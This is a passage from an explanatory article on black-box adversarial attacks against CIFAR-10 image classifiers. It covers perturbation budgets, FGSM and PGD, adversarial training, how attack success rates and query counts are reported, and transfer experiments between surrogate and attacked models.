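# Black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers: targeted and non-targeted success, and transfer to other models

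## The classifier, the attacker and the altered image

A black-box attack on an image classifier alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacker has no access to the classifier's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a person looking at it usually notices nothing odd. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than images with much stronger random noise.

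NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the modern form of the problem to 2013, when Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently used gradient optimisation to make images that mislead a classifier. Both methods needed white-box access, meaning full access to the network. But Szegedy et al. also noticed that an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another, which made it possible to attack a model without seeing inside it.

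### CIFAR-10 and what a classifier returns

Much of the research on these attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 per class. Attack studies normally draw their starting images from the test set. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could count as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class.

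Errors on CIFAR-10 are easy to interpret because its ten classes are distinct, so almost any wrong label is a real error. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, an attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, which Kurakin and colleagues considered an uninteresting mistake.

Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. One image is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which many papers divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

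A neural network turns those 3,072 numbers into ten, one per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the standard vocabulary. The raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. The relative probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares ordinary models with models trained to resist attack, reports that the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered test images correctly.

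### How much the attacker may change

Write $x$ for the original image and $x^*$ for the altered one. The difference, $\delta = x^* - x$, is the perturbation. Without a limit on its size the exercise would be pointless, since the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a truck. Most CIFAR-10 studies use one of two limits:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$$

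The first, the l-infinity limit, caps how much any single colour value can change, but not how many values change. The second, the l2 limit, caps the straight-line distance between the two images. In both, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For a pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 3, the attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 11, because no value can go below zero. The attacker can change the other 1,023 pixels at the same time, within the same limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes this budget as $\epsilon = 8$, while the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026), which still uses it, writes 0.031. Away from the ends of the scale, each number has 17 permitted values, so roughly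 $10^{3780}$ altered images fall within the budget, far too many to try them all.

An l2 limit of 0.5, with pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale, restricts the combined change across the whole image. The attacker could change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by only about 2.3 steps out of 255 each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 would give an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the limit, and Bunzel therefore treats l2 at 0.5 as the weaker threat. Success rates under the two limits are not comparable.

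Neither limit measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner, who also used a third distance that counts the altered pixels, say that none of the three is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker allowed to change each value by more than 0.5 can make any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust at that limit.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why eight steps out of 255 can be enough to cause a misclassification. It begins with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of the weights. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is about 96 times the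 average weight size. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by less than twice the size of a typical weight. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### Any wrong label, or one in particular

Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model returns, $y$ the true label and $t$ some other class that the attacker has picked in advance. In the notation of Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, the attacker looks for an $x^*$ within the budget such that

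$$f(x^*) \ne y \quad \text{(non-targeted)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x^*) = t \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

Many papers write "untargeted" instead of "non-targeted". They also often call the model under attack the "target model". That term is unrelated to the target class $t$, so "attacked model" is clearer.

On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten labels count as success for a non-targeted attack, and one counts for a targeted attack. Every targeted success is also a non-targeted success, but the reverse isn't true. If an attacker wants a cat classified as "truck" and gets "dog", the attack has succeeded at the non-targeted task and failed at the targeted one.

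The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the target class $t$ is chosen. Carlini and Wagner separate an average case, with $t$ drawn at random from the wrong labels, from a best case and a worst case, in which the attacker tries every wrong label and reports the easiest or the hardest. The best case is close to a non-targeted attack, though it takes more work. Kurakin and colleagues instead used the class that the model rated least likely for the original image, which is usually very different from the true class, such as an airplane for a dog. A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these rules was used.

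### Following the gradient

Black-box attackers borrow their basic attacks from the white-box setting. These attacks start from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. The common choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when the model is confident in the right answer. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

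The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, showing how the loss responds to a small increase in that value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, throws away the size of each slope, keeps its sign, and moves every value by the whole budget in that direction:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

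For a targeted attack the attacker lowers the loss for the target class instead. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) prints the two versions together, and only the sign and the label differ:

$$x^* = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

FGSM needs only one gradient computation. If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, no other perturbation of that size could raise it more. In 2014, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 pushed one CIFAR-10 network to an error rate of 87.15%. The inputs were on a different scale, so that budget does not translate directly into the 8/255 used today.

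Real losses curve, so a slope measured at the original image may be wrong a few steps away. The iterated version takes small steps and measures again after each. It usually goes by the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a clipping operation that moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget and keeps all values between 0 and 255. As before, replacing the plus with a minus and $y$ with $t$ gives the targeted attack. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten at a budget of 8. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 from a random starting point within the budget, with seven steps in training and twenty in their hardest test. Seven such steps could move a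 value 14 from its starting point, so clipping is needed to keep it within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as good as a gradient attack gets. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five example images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because there could still be a much better perturbation that gradients do not lead to.

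Both formulas contain $\theta$, which a black-box attacker does not have. The attacker can instead run FGSM or PGD on a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns, and submit the resulting images to the attacked model in the hope that they work there too. This is a transfer attack. The attacker can also send the attacked model queries, which are images to label, and use its outputs to work out which changes help.

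### Training on adversarial examples

The main defence uses the same attacks. In adversarial training, the developer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions. Mądry and colleagues recast the idea as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

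The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Robustness depends heavily on which attack is used in training. At a budget of 8, networks trained against FGSM learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations but showed no resistance to PGD. The PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under a twenty-step white-box attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% with normal training of the wide network.

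Those figures are from 2017. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compares at 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The defence has improved a lot, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. Training also still takes a lot of computation, as NIST notes, because the developer has to keep generating attacks throughout.

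### What a black-box attacker may see and own

An attacker with no access to a model's parameters may still see some of its outputs. In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sort attackers first by what the attacked model returns: no answers before the final attempt, only the predicted label, scores for the top $k$ classes, or scores for every class. Attacks that use scores are called score-based. Those that use only labels are called label-only, or in other papers "decision-based" or "hard-label".

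Suppose, for example, that a model gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.0004 for "truck", and a small change to the image moves these to 0.88 and 0.0006. An attacker who sees all ten scores knows that the change lowered "cat" and raised "truck". An attacker who sees only the top class and its score can see the fall in "cat" but not the rise in "truck", which is enough to guide a non-targeted attack but not one aimed at "truck". An attacker who sees only the label gets "cat" both times, and one who sees no output learns nothing from the change.

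All of these arrangements exist in commercial products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for a few top classes, and photo-tagging apps, which show labels without scores. Some services also charge for queries, and a million queries to Clarifai, an image-recognition service, cost about 2,400 dollars at the time. In the paper's targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 when the attacker could see all scores to 2.7 million when it could see only the top label.

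Attackers also differ in the data and models they start with. Suya and colleagues ask how closely the attacker's data resemble the attacked model's training data, whether there are enough of them to train a useful model, and whether ready-made surrogates are available. Attackers have an unusual advantage with CIFAR-10 because its training images are public, so a researcher can train a surrogate on the same data that the attacked model learned from. Against a company's private model, an attacker would more likely have many loosely similar images, and Suya and colleagues found hardly any work on that situation.

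NIST reserves the term "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system beyond its outputs. It classes attackers who know the architecture, or have data distributed like the training set, as "gray-box". By that standard, an attack that uses a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images is gray-box. CIFAR-10 experiments usually use "black-box" more loosely, to mean only that the attacker cannot access the model's parameters or gradients. This definition includes an attacker with the same training data, the same architecture and unlimited queries that return ten class probabilities, as well as one with a surrogate trained on unrelated photographs and a single attempt.

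## How success, queries and image changes are counted

The same attack can get very different scores depending on what its testers count. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly. An attacker alters all 10,000 within the budget, and the classifier then labels 6,300 correctly. Its accuracy under attack is 63% and its error rate is 37%. But the classifier already got 1,000 images wrong before the attack. If those 1,000 stay wrong, the attacker has caused errors on 2,700 of the 9,000 images that were labeled correctly, which is a success rate of 30%.

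Accuracy under attack is the useful figure for someone who has to rely on the classifier. The success rate is better for judging the attack, because it gives the attacker no credit for the classifier's own mistakes. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy before the attack, $a_1$ the accuracy after it, and $r$ the share of all test images that go from a wrong label to the right one. The success rate is then

$$s = \frac{a_0 - a_1 + r}{a_0}$$

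With $r = 0$ this gives (0.90 − 0.63)/0.90, or 30%. The formula includes $r$ because altering a misclassified image sometimes makes the classifier label it correctly by accident. If that happened to all 1,000 misclassified images, only 5,300 of the images that were originally classified correctly would still be classified correctly, and the success rate would be 41%. Testers can keep $r$ at zero by not altering misclassified images.

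### Which images go into the percentage

Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, ran 15 attacks against 16 models, eight of them trained on CIFAR-10. They use one denominator for non-targeted attacks and another for targeted ones:

$$\text{non-targeted: } \frac{\#\{f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x^*) \ne y\}}{\#\{f(x) = y\}} \qquad \text{targeted: } \frac{\#\{f(x^*) = t\}}{\#\{\text{all images}\}}$$

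The targeted version counts a few successes that require no attack. In the invented example, if $t$ is a random wrong label, the classifier already assigns $t$ to about 111 of the 1,000 misclassified images, so leaving every image unchanged gives a success rate of 1.1%. This rate would be higher for a less accurate classifier.

Ranking models by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order from ranking them by attack success rate. Dong and colleagues tried a transfer attack at 8/255 on two defended CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 58.9% for a model that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and from 66.3% to 56.7% for a model trained to have provable robustness. The JPEG model was still more accurate under attack. But assuming that images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the attack succeeded on 27% of the images the JPEG model first got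 right, compared with 14% for the other model.

Many attack papers start only from images that the model labels correctly, so that its existing errors don't count as successful attacks. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) samples 1,000 such images from ImageNet to avoid "artificially inflating the success rate". *ADBA* (2024), which introduces a label-only attack, divides the number of successes by all 1,000 test cases. Its success rate is comparable only if the model labelled all 1,000 correctly before the attack.

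Images misclassified before any attack can distort query counts too. In a plot of the queries needed for each ImageNet image, Zheng and colleagues counted these images as zero queries for score-based attacks but left them out for label-only attacks. If 900 images took 500 queries each and 100 were counted as zero, the average would be 450, even though every attack took 500.

Papers also differ on what makes a label wrong. Suya and colleagues compare the model's label with the true label of the original image, and note that one could instead compare it with the model's own first prediction. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) uses the first prediction, and counts any change in the top label within 2,000 queries as a success. If a model calls a cat "dog" and, after the attack, calls it "cat", the attack succeeds under the second rule because the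 label changed, but fails under the first because the new label is correct. The two rules agree if the tester starts only from images the model labels correctly. Google Cloud Vision returns a list of labels, so when Li and colleagues attacked it, they aimed instead to remove the original top three from the list.

A transfer attack's successes can also be divided by the number of images that fooled the surrogate. This follows from a literal reading of *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), which describes transfer as the case where images that fool the surrogate also fool the attacked model. Suppose that in the invented example, 5,400 of the 9,000 altered images fool the surrogate, and all 2,700 successes are among them. The transfer rate is then 50%, compared with the 30% calculated above for the same attack.

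### A fixed budget or the smallest change

There are two ways to set up an attack experiment. In the first, the tester fixes the budget $\epsilon$, the attacker looks for any misclassified image within it, and the result is a success rate. In the second, the attacker must end with a misclassified image and tries to bring it as close to the original as possible:

$$\min_{x^*} \|x^* - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \ne y$$

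Here the result is a distance. The success rate, if anyone reports it, is close to 100% by construction.

Score-based attacks mostly use the fixed budget, and label-only attacks mostly use the smallest change, as Zheng and colleagues describe. A label alone doesn't show whether a small step away from the original has helped. A label-only attacker therefore usually starts from an image that the model doesn't label "cat", perhaps a photograph of a truck, and moves it towards the original cat image while checking that the label doesn't change to "cat".

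Suppose an attack of this second kind gets five images misclassified, at l2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Its success rate is 100%, with a median distance of 0.6. Under a budget of 0.5, its success rate would be 40%, and under a budget of 1.0 it would be 80%. A fixed-budget attack that scores 70% at 0.5 would therefore be much stronger, even though 70% looks worse than 100%.

In an example from Mahmood and Rathbun, Square Attack, a score-based method, had a reported non-targeted success rate of 92.2% on an ImageNet model, and ZO-ADMM had 100% on the same type of model. The 92.2% counts only images within a distance limit, while the 100% has no such limit, so the two rates can't be used to tell which attack is better. Mahmood and Rathbun checked 20 attacks for three conditions: a wrong label, a query cap and a distance limit. In their table, nine of the 20 success rates have no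 distance limit, and only two meet all three conditions. The table is a rough guide, since it lists Li and colleagues' attack as having no query cap, although they stopped at 2,000 queries.

A tester can convert either kind of result into the other. For a smallest-change attack, the tester counts how many final distances fall below $\epsilon$, as in the five-image example, and can use the same distances for every $\epsilon$. For a fixed-budget attack, Dong and colleagues run a binary search over $\epsilon$ to find the smallest budget at which the attack works on each image. Each step of that search runs a new attack, so the query count for a single budget doesn't include all the queries used.

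Even after conversion, a median distance and a success rate at one fixed distance can rank two models differently. In the JPEG comparison above, the median distance needed to fool the model was 0.039 for the JPEG model and 0.044 for the other. The JPEG model is therefore weaker by median distance, even though it is more accurate at 8/255.

### Means, medians and the query cap

Attacks that use queries are also measured by how many they need. Most images take few queries and some take thousands, so the mean is usually well above the median. *ADBA* reports means below 800 and medians below 400. Its attack uses 30 to 40% fewer queries than RayS, an earlier label-only attack, when compared by mean, and 50% fewer when compared by median. The mean is the better guide to the total number of queries needed to attack many images. The median describes a typical image and doesn't show how many queries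 the hard ones take.

Every experiment caps how long an attack can run on an image, and an attack that hasn't succeeded by then counts as a failure. Li and colleagues chose a cap of 2,000 queries because they considered 10,000 unrealistically high. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) uses 5,000 for its tests on public challenge models, Zheng and colleagues use 10,000, and Dong and colleagues use 20,000. Caps for targeted attacks are often higher. Some papers cap iterations instead of queries, and a single iteration may use several queries.

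The cap matters most when a paper reports average queries. Many papers average over successful attacks only, and this can make a worse attack look better. Take ten images, five easy and five hard, with a cap of 1,000 queries:

| | Easy images | Hard images | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 queries each | fails on all five | 50% | 100 | 550 |
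| Attack B | 80 queries each | 900 queries each | 100% | 490 | 490 |

Attack B needs fewer queries than attack A on every easy image and also succeeds on the hard ones. Yet its mean query count over successes is almost five times as high, because that mean excludes A's failures but includes B's slow successes on the hard images. If each failure is counted as 1,000 queries, B has the lower mean.

*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tests an attack that takes its direction from a surrogate model's gradient. The simplest version always follows that gradient. The most elaborate version tries the opposite direction when the gradient doesn't help, and if that fails too, it estimates a new direction from random queries. Against one CIFAR-10 network, with an l2 limit of 1.0 and a cap of 10,000 queries, the simple version averaged 152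 queries over its successes and the elaborate one averaged 555. But the simple version succeeded on only 39.8% of the images, while the elaborate one succeeded on all of them. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the simple version's mean rises to 6,077 and the elaborate one's stays at 555. The simple version's median rises from 21 to 10,000 because it failed on more than half of the images.

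In the same tables, including failures in the mean query count reverses the order of two established attacks. On another CIFAR-10 network, SignHunter averaged 512 queries over its successes, and RGF, a method that estimates gradients from random queries, averaged 889. But SignHunter's success rate was 85.8%, compared with 98.9% for RGF. With failures included, SignHunter averaged 1,861 queries and RGF averaged 989.

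Including failures is an improvement, but it makes the mean depend on the cap. With a cap of 10,000 instead of 1,000, attack A's mean would be 5,050, assuming it still failed on the hard images, and B's would still be 490. The tester's choice of cap therefore determines whether B looks slightly better or ten times better. Li and colleagues report both means and warn that the mean over successes gives "a false sense" for attacks with low success rates.

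### Success at every number of queries

A curve avoids most of these problems. It plots $S(q)$, the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within $q$ queries. In the table above, A's curve jumps to 50% at 100 queries and stays there. B's jumps to 50% at 80 queries and to 100% at 900. B's curve is never below A's, so B succeeds on at least as large a share of images as A under any query cap.

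The curve also contains the mean. If $Q$ is the cap and failures count as $Q$ queries, then

$$\text{mean queries} = Q - \sum_{q=0}^{Q-1} S(q)$$

The sum is the area under the curve, which Li and colleagues report as a separate measure. In one of their ImageNet tests, with $Q = 2{,}000$, an earlier attack called Bandits averaged 648 queries with failures included, and their own averaged 481. The formula gives areas of 1,352 and 1,519, and the paper reports 1,352.7 and 1,519.6. The area therefore gives no information beyond the mean with failures included. It does correct the ranking given by the mean over successes, which puts Bandits slightly ahead, with 409 queries against 427.

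A curve of success rate against queries shows differences that an average hides. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* compares two versions of its method on ImageNet, and the one that succeeds faster at first ends with the lower success rate, so the better choice depends on how many queries the attacker can make. *Square Attack* (2019) explains that this method's curve flattens because each change it adds is at right angles to the earlier ones, so it cannot undo a bad early choice. The same paper reports that its own attack led all the others by more than 10% on one ImageNet model between 100 and 1,000 queries, which a single success rate at the usual cap of 10,000 would not show.

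*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* adds a second plot, which shows the mean queries per success when each attack reaches a given success rate. This is another way to deal with the averaging bias, because an attack that gives up on half the images is compared with other attacks at the same 50% success rate and no longer benefits from giving up.

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting results in two curves, one against queries or iterations and one against the perturbation budget. In their white-box tests on CIFAR-10, the ranking of two adversarially trained models depended on the budget. TRADES was more accurate under attack at 0.05 and the PGD-trained model at 0.15, so testing at only one of those budgets would have missed the reversal.

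### Budgets still differ

The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 has been 8/255 for years, but authors can choose another. In *GRAPE*, Suwandi and Yin (2026) attack CIFAR-10 with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. They let the attacker change each colour value by up to 0.2. On the usual 0-to-1 scale that is 51/255, more than six times the standard budget, so a colour value of 120 could end up anywhere from 69 to 171.

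The new attack needed 341 queries on average, and random search needed 3,222. The reported average speed-up across two datasets and eight competing methods was 5.4 times. All the methods worked under the same budget, so this is reasonable evidence that the new attack beats those eight, which are random search and seven other forms of Bayesian optimisation. It isn't evidence that 341 is a low number for CIFAR-10. In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Square Attack averaged between 126 and 412 queries on four CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with failures included and success rates of at least 99.9%. The networks were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but Square Attack dates from 2019 and needed about as many queries with less than a sixth of the budget.

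The number of dimensions is also odd. Suwandi and Yin give it as 32 × 32 = 1,024, which is the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but the image has 3,072 colour values. Their figure would be right if the attack changed the red, green and blue values of each pixel by the same amount, or if it used greyscale images. Otherwise the attacker is searching a space with three times as many dimensions as the paper states. The difference matters because the method's selling point is that it copes with many dimensions.

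Suwandi and Yin count a failed attack as using the full query budget, so their means don't have the bias described above. However, their CIFAR-10 means use a cap of 4,000 queries, while their success curves use 2,000. The curves also use only 50 images per dataset, so each image changes the success rate by two percentage points. At a success rate near 90%, the standard error is about four points, compared with about one point for 1,000 images.

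The MNIST query counts reported for random search are inconsistent. The paper caps queries at 2,000 but gives a mean of 1,971 with a standard deviation of 498. For ten runs with that cap and mean, the standard deviation can be at most about 92, which happens when nine runs use 2,000 queries and one uses 1,710. Either some runs exceeded the cap or the reported standard deviation is wrong. The error doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 numbers, and readers can detect it only because the paper states its cap.

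For a reader to compare one black-box result with another, each paper has to state:

- the attacked model, its accuracy on unaltered images, and any surrogate that the attacker used;
- how many images the attacker started from, and whether the model first labelled all of them correctly;
- whether success means any wrong label, a changed label or a chosen one, and in the last case how the tester chose it;
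- the number of images that the success rate divides by;
- the distance measure, the budget, the scale of the pixel values and how many values the attacker could change independently;
- whether the attacker worked within a fixed budget or looked for the smallest change, with the full spread of distances in the second case;
- what the model returned for each query, and how many queries one iteration used;
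- the query cap, and whether the averages include failures;
- the mean and median number of queries, with the success rate at several points below the cap;
- for transfer attacks, how much computation the attacker spent on the surrogate, which Suya and colleagues would measure by running time.

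## Experiments that try one model's adversarial images on another

A transfer experiment has four steps:

1. Choose one or more surrogates whose parameters and gradients are available.
2. Run a gradient attack such as PGD on each surrogate, with the same starting images and the same budget.
3. Submit each altered image once to every attacked model, without revising it afterwards.
4. Fill in a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each attacked model.

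A tester can easily break the third step without noticing. For example, a tester who tries five settings of an attack and reports only the one that fools the attacked model most often has in effect queried that model.

The results that follow are for non-targeted attacks on undefended models.

### Which cells of the table are black-box results

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a table of this kind for ImageNet models. The excerpt below shows the percentage of test images that each model still labels correctly after PGD with a budget of 10/255.

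| Images made on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-169 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered) | 70.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| VGG-16 | **2.5** | 4.3 | 53.2 | 48.3 | 58.7 | 61.1 |
| DenseNet-169 | 38.5 | 40.5 | **5.0** | 21.2 | 45.0 | 58.3 |

In the bold cells, which form the diagonal of a full table, the surrogate and the attacked model are the same network. These are white-box results, because PGD used the attacked model's own gradients. They confirm that the attack works on its own surrogate, but a black-box attacker couldn't obtain them. Zhang and colleagues mark such cells with an asterisk but still include them in their averages. For images made on VGG-16, the average accuracy over their seven models is 39.1%, or 45.2% without the white-box cell.

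The transfer rates in the table differ by direction. Images made on VGG-16 caused DenseNet-169 to lose about 30% of its correct answers, while images made on DenseNet-169 caused VGG-16 to lose about 45%. A transfer rate for two models should therefore specify which one the images were made on.

The surrogate and the attacked model can differ in architecture, random seed, training data and training method, and each difference can change the result. Adversarial images made on VGG-16 reduced the accuracy of VGG-19, a larger version of the same architecture, to 4.3%, almost as low as the white-box figure. Inception-v3 still had 61.1% accuracy on the same images. Someone who tested only VGG-19 would wrongly conclude that transfer nearly always works.

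Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same architecture and images but different random seeds give networks with different parameters. An attack that uses one network's adversarial images on the other assumes that the attacker has guessed the architecture and has CIFAR-10's training images, which are public.

A surrogate's training method can greatly affect how well adversarial images transfer. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) kept the attack fixed and changed the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, images made on a normally trained ResNet-18 had an 83.9% success rate against two other normally trained networks, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Images made on two adversarially trained surrogates had success rates of 29.1% and 24.9%. The order was reversed on ImageNet at 16/255, where a normally trained surrogate had a success rate of 43.9% and two adversarially trained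 ones had 76.0% and 82.1%. Advice about choosing a surrogate that is based on ImageNet results can therefore be wrong for CIFAR-10.

A transfer table can also include white-box results by accident, when the same model is used as both surrogate and target. Jiang and Chen point out that the defended CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers, are natural choices for both roles. Their released code stops if a model appears in both lists. In one CIFAR-10 experiment described below, an ordinary attack averages 43.1% on six unseen networks, and including the surrogate would raise the average to 51.2%.

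### Details that shift a transfer rate

The success rate again depends on which images are counted, and a transfer experiment can also count only those that both models first label correctly. Jiang and Chen find that this choice changes a rate by whole percentage points. Their CIFAR-10 rates above count all images, including the roughly 5% that the attacked models mislabel without an attack. Assuming those images stay mislabelled, counting only images first labelled correctly lowers 83.9% to about 83% and 24.9% to about 21%, a larger correction where fewer images transfer.

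The choice of software can affect the success rate more than the choice of denominator. Jiang and Chen used two public code libraries to run nominally the same attack on ImageNet, making adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and testing them on Swin-B. The success rate was 40.9% with one library and 23.9% with the other. The libraries have different default settings for the number of steps, the step size and image preprocessing. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the methods they compare.

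*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) recommends saving the altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, because several studies test images with colour values that ordinary image files can't store. During an attack, a colour value can be 127.4, which a PNG file has to round to 127. Such fractions usually appear when an attack starts from a random point or uses a neural network to generate the perturbation, but not when it starts from the original photograph and changes every value by whole steps, such as 2/255. JPG compression also discards some detail, so it is a harder test than PNG.

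### Images made by querying one model

Some papers use "transfer" for a different measurement. The attacker queries one black-box model many times until an image fools it, and the tester then tries that image on other models. This method uses no surrogate gradients. The result shows whether the image exploits a weakness that other models share, but not how well an attacker would do without queries.

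Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, tested whether adversarial images made for one CIFAR-10 network also fool modified versions of it. Their attack searches for a few pixels whose alteration lowers the probability of the true class, changes them, and continues nearby until the label changes. On the Network-in-Network architecture, successful attacks altered between 3% and 4% of an image's pixels, or about 35 of the 1,024. They also trained several versions of the network with different learning rates, filter sizes and numbers of layers. Between 25% and 43% of the images that fooled the original network also fooled the modified ones.

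These percentages are shares of the first attack's successes, and they were measured on close relatives of the original network, which should make transfer easier. The modified networks may also have misclassified some of the images before they were altered, since the networks in the paper misclassified roughly 12% to 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The result is good evidence that pixels found by querying one network can matter to another, but little evidence about networks with a different design. It also can't be compared with rates at 8/255, because this attack makes large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to all of them.

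### A surrogate trained on the attacked model's answers

An attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one by querying the attacked model. The attacker sends images to the model, records the label it returns for each, and trains a network, called the substitute, on those labels. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the attacked model. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan credit Papernot et al. with the first black-box attack on deep networks, which worked this way and used FGSM as the gradient attack.

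The attack needs only labels, not probabilities. It uses its queries to train a substitute that can serve for many images, rather than querying the model about each image in turn. If training the substitute takes 20,000 queries, an attacker who alters one photograph uses all 20,000 for it, but one who alters 10,000 photographs uses two per photograph, plus one submission each. A table of queries per image wouldn't show this difference unless it stated how many images shared the training queries. The substitute also has to be similar enough to the attacked model for the images to transfer, and good agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee that.

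*Contract And Conquer* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 surrogate for 100 epochs by knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. It attacks two CIFAR-10 models, a ResNet-50 with 94.65% accuracy and ViT-B, a transformer, with 96.89%. The method has one version for models that return only labels and another for models that return scores. The surrogate's architecture differs from both attacked models, though much less from the ResNet-50 than from the transformer. Its training images come from CIFAR-10, so the attacker in this experiment still has images from the dataset that the attacked models classify.

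### Momentum and random transformations

A plain iterated attack fools its own surrogate much more often than it fools other models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 4/255, half the usual one. Twenty steps of the iterated attack fooled the surrogate on every image but fooled six other networks on an average of only 43.1% of images. Single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 84.8% of images and the other networks on an average of 30.5%. On one of the six, PyramidNet, FGSM did slightly better than the iterated attack, with 13.2% against 12.7%.

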